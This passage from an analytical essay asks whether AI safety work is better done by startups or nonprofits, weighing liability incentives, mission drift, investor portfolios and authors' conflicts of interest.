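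*0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 × s = 0.9 + s*

This exceeds 1.59 only if *s* is above 0.69. A company that would move half its staff to other products after growing tenfold would therefore do less for the original problem, on average, than the charity. If the chance of growth is 20%, the threshold for *s* falls to about 0.4.

Carol also points out that AI safety's donors got their money from companies, especially Facebook. That is a good reason to start a profitable company, but the company needn't have anything to do with safety.

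### Who pays and who benefits

Carol's essay also argues against relying on sales. Companies earn money only from "excludable goods for users who can pay," meaning things a seller can withhold from anyone who doesn't pay, but a safer AI system protects many people who never bought anything.

Suppose two monitoring services each cost $60,000 a year to provide. The first prevents $1 million in expected harm, but only $50,000 of it would fall on the customer. The second prevents $300,000, of which $200,000 would fall on the customer. A company can sell only the second, even though the first prevents more than three times as much harm.

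Liability law could change this. If customers had to pay for half the harm they caused to others, the first service would be worth $525,000 to its buyer and the second $250,000, so a company would have good reason to offer the first. *AI Safety Needs Startups* adds that governments can more easily require a safety product once companies can buy it. But liability works only if someone can trace the harm to a company that can pay for it, which is doubtful for the largest catastrophes.

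Critics admit that nonprofits also bend their work to please funders. They consider this a smaller problem because most AI safety grantmakers are at least trying to reduce the risk from AI. Some critics advise founders to apply for grants first and start a company only if that fails. If many founders follow this advice, companies will disproportionately pursue ideas that grantmakers rejected. Companies' research could then look less important than nonprofits' even if legal form had no effect on research agendas.

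Another objection is that founders can easily justify each step toward what sells, as Apollo's chief executive warned. Such steps are hard to judge. For example, Seldon Labs, the accelerator that Luthien joined, said in a request for funding that one of the most likely ways its program could fail was that companies would drift away from safety-critical problems. When a commenter asked what it had achieved for its first group of companies, one of its founders mentioned helping them make "pivots into more viable business models to support their mission," though a critic could call some of those pivots drift.

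Safety companies also add little if others would have sold the same thing anyway. *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it* argues for commercial safety work, but its author agreed with a commenter that commercial AI already gives reliability and security a healthy priority. *AI safety undervalues founders* names six venture-backed AI security startups that launched in a single year, which suggests that security has no shortage of founders.

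*AI Safety Needs Startups* replies that markets can leave obvious gaps for years. Online payments had existed since the 1990s, but Stripe, which made them easy for programmers to set up, started only in 2010. The example shows that such gaps exist but not how common they are. A founder could check for one by asking potential customers what they use now and what else they have considered.

### How many examples make a pattern?

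In the comments on *AI Safety Needs Startups*, one critic wrote that AI safety companies "almost inevitably" end up making things worse. A co-author replied that there were too few known examples to call this a pattern. The co-author considered Anthropic the strongest example, since it now speeds up the development of advanced AI, but noted that it had also argued for limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

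Anthropic may not be a good guide to small startups. Weiss argues that startups less well known than OpenAI or Anthropic have more trouble persuading investors and staff to accept protective governance terms. Small companies may therefore have fewer protections, though they need far less money.

Four companies' records cast doubt on the claim that safety companies drift "almost inevitably." Conjecture, Coordinal, Goodfire and Gray Swan all began as companies, and only Conjecture shows much sign of lasting drift. If 90% of safety companies drifted, the chance that no more than one of these four would do so is about 0.4%. The four aren't a random sample, and Goodfire and Gray Swan are only two years old, but drift doesn't seem almost inevitable in a company's first few years.

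Researchers would need many more cases to show that companies drift more often than nonprofits. If 20% of nonprofits and 40% of companies drifted, they would need about 80 organizations of each kind to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If 60% of companies drifted instead, about 23 of each would be enough.

The smaller study is probably feasible. *Can startups be impactful in AI safety?* (Kran and Vaidheeswaran, 2024) counts more than 20 startups in model evaluation alone. The Safe AI Fund has more than 25 companies in its portfolio, according to Superscout's *SAIF (Safe AI Fund)*. The fund could record each company's research plan when it invests and check two years later what the company is working on. Until someone does this, the shortage of known examples is weak evidence of how common drift is, because nobody has looked at most of the companies.

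### Disagreements about facts and about importance

Some of these disputes are about facts that researchers could check, such as how long grants take and how often companies abandon their original problem. Another dispute is about whether tools built for today's AI will still work on much more capable systems. In its essay, AE Studio calls this a serious worry but argues that a company would probably notice when a method stopped working and could use the failure to convince others of the danger. It adds that very fast progress would make this harder. A company could test its own product by taking a monitor built for one generation of models and running it unchanged on the next.

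Some critics think safety companies will speed up AI development by making AI more useful. A co-writer of the AE Studio essay guessed that restraint by safety-minded people slows progress in AI capabilities by at most 5%, while probably halving progress in safety. Nobody has measured either effect, and doing so would be hard.

People also disagree about which harms matter most, and therefore about whether a product such as a content filter counts as safety work. A few critics think unreliable AI is safer for now, because its mistakes hold back mass surveillance and highly persuasive advertising. Better sales figures wouldn't change their minds, since they object to what the successful product would do.

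Investors and critics agree about the worst risks more than the tone of the debate suggests. Ralston, a former president of the startup accelerator Y Combinator who now runs the Safe AI Fund, argues in *How profits can drive AI safety* that safety must become profitable to spread. But Ralston also writes that purely profit-driven solutions are unlikely to work against threats to humanity's existence from misaligned AI, and that these threats call for public investment and international cooperation.

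### What safety investors fund

The portfolios of specialist funds show which kinds of work have attracted investors. Superscout, an investor directory, names 12 companies backed by Juniper Ventures, and Ralston names three backed by the Safe AI Fund. Two companies are on both lists, so the lists cover 13 companies in total.

| Main type of work | Companies | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability and alignment research | Goodfire, Softmax | 2 |
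| Testing and monitoring AI models and agents | Apollo Research, Gray Swan, Haize Labs, Andon Labs | 4 |
| Insurance, certification and checks on where AI runs | AI Underwriting Company, Lucid Computing | 2 |
| Cyber defense, content moderation and identity checks | Chimera Cybersecurity, Musubi Labs, Alien | 3 |
| Forecasting and personal AI tools | FutureSearch, Workshop Labs | 2 |

The number of safety companies on this list depends on the definition. Only Goodfire, Softmax and Apollo clearly do research on models' internals, alignment or scheming. The count rises to eight if it includes the other companies that test AI systems or verify how people use them. All 13 count under the definitions the funds use. Ralston's definition is "very broad" and includes tools for business negotiation, according to TechCrunch's *Former Y Combinator president Geoff Ralston launches new AI 'safety' fund*.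 DNV, which invested $2.5 million in Juniper's second fund, describes Juniper's field as AI assurance.

Coordinal's founder said that investors mostly wanted security software, but only Chimera on this list sells conventional cybersecurity. A broader count would include Gray Swan and Haize Labs, which specialize in attacking models to find weaknesses; Lucid, which checks where AI runs; and Alien, which verifies identity. That makes five companies, fewer than half the list. The founder's description fits Seldon's second group of companies better. Seldon Lab advertised its six teams as working on cyber defense for critical infrastructure, new methods of AI control, and tools for observing what AI systems do.

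*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists interpretability among the three largest categories of technical safety organizations, but Goodfire is the only interpretability company among the 13. Even so, its $150 million was about a third of all the money in New Market Pitch's count for early 2026. Investors seem willing to put a lot of money into one version of basic research, but they haven't yet shown that they will fund many.

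The totals depend even more on which companies are labeled AI safety. NeuronFeed, another directory, includes Anthropic, which has raised more than $67.6 billion over its lifetime. New Market Pitch must have left out Safe Superintelligence, because that company's $2 billion round in 2025 is more than twice the total for all 33 deals.

The tally also covers only two funds, and all three companies that Seldon names from its first group are in Juniper's portfolio too, so the views of a few investors strongly affect which companies appear. Portfolios also omit the proposals that investors rejected. A fund that received 50 proposals for deception research and backed none would look the same as one that received no such proposals.

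### What founders and investors leave out

The people who write these essays often have a stake in the answer. *AI Safety Needs Startups* has two authors, one who was building a safety company and one who had started an incubator program for founders. One author of the AE Studio essay disclosed an investment in OpenAI, and the essay thanks Eric Ho, who co-founded Goodfire, and David Langer, whom Longterm Wiki lists as managing partner of Lionheart Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. Grantmakers also have a stake, since they would lose influence if more founders turned to investors.

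Sources that seem independent may also share a backer. *AI safety ecosystem research notes*, which followed an attempt to map the field in spring 2026, reports that the investor Nick Fitz held senior positions at Seldon, Lucid Computing, Andon Labs and Workshop Labs. The overlap is unsurprising, because Fitz had funded many safety organizations. But if all four recommended venture capital, their agreement would be weaker evidence than the same advice from four unconnected groups.

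Statements against a speaker's own interest deserve more weight. Ralston had nothing obvious to gain by admitting that profit won't solve the gravest problems, and neither did Seldon by warning funders about drift. Timing also matters, as it did in Conjecture's history. Eric Ho left a recruiting company out of concern about catastrophic risk and argued for alignment companies in *Some for-profit AI alignment org ideas* before Goodfire existed. His belief in the for-profit route therefore wasn't just a defense of Goodfire, though having already built a successful company might have inclined him to favor companies.

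Outsiders have speculated about how Ought's donors, who haven't spoken for themselves, felt about its sale of Elicit. The research notes compare the sale to what critics call OpenAI's theft from its charity, and raise the question of how the donors felt. A friend of Elicit's founders replied that they were probably pleased. The friend estimated that Ought had spent about $10 million in total and received about $8 million for its shares in Elicit, which it could now give to other projects. That payment weakens the charge of theft considerably, but it doesn't show whether the donors wanted a literature search tool or more research on supervising AI.

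The largest gap in the record is information about failed groups. *AI Safety Needs Startups* argues that companies fail visibly while unsuccessful research disappears unnoticed. But the reason for a company's closure usually isn't visible, and few founders write about failure as openly as Coordinal's did. The research notes describe many safety projects that consist of a website, a statement about the importance of the problem and no later activity.

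Without accounts from the organizations that closed, a lot of drift could go unnoticed. If 20 startups began with research agendas and ten survived, two of the survivors and six of the ten that closed might have drifted. Someone who studied only the survivors would find a drift rate of 20%, when the true rate was 40%. The survivors' rate could also be too high. If the ten that closed had all refused to change their research, as Coordinal largely did, the true rate would be only 10%.
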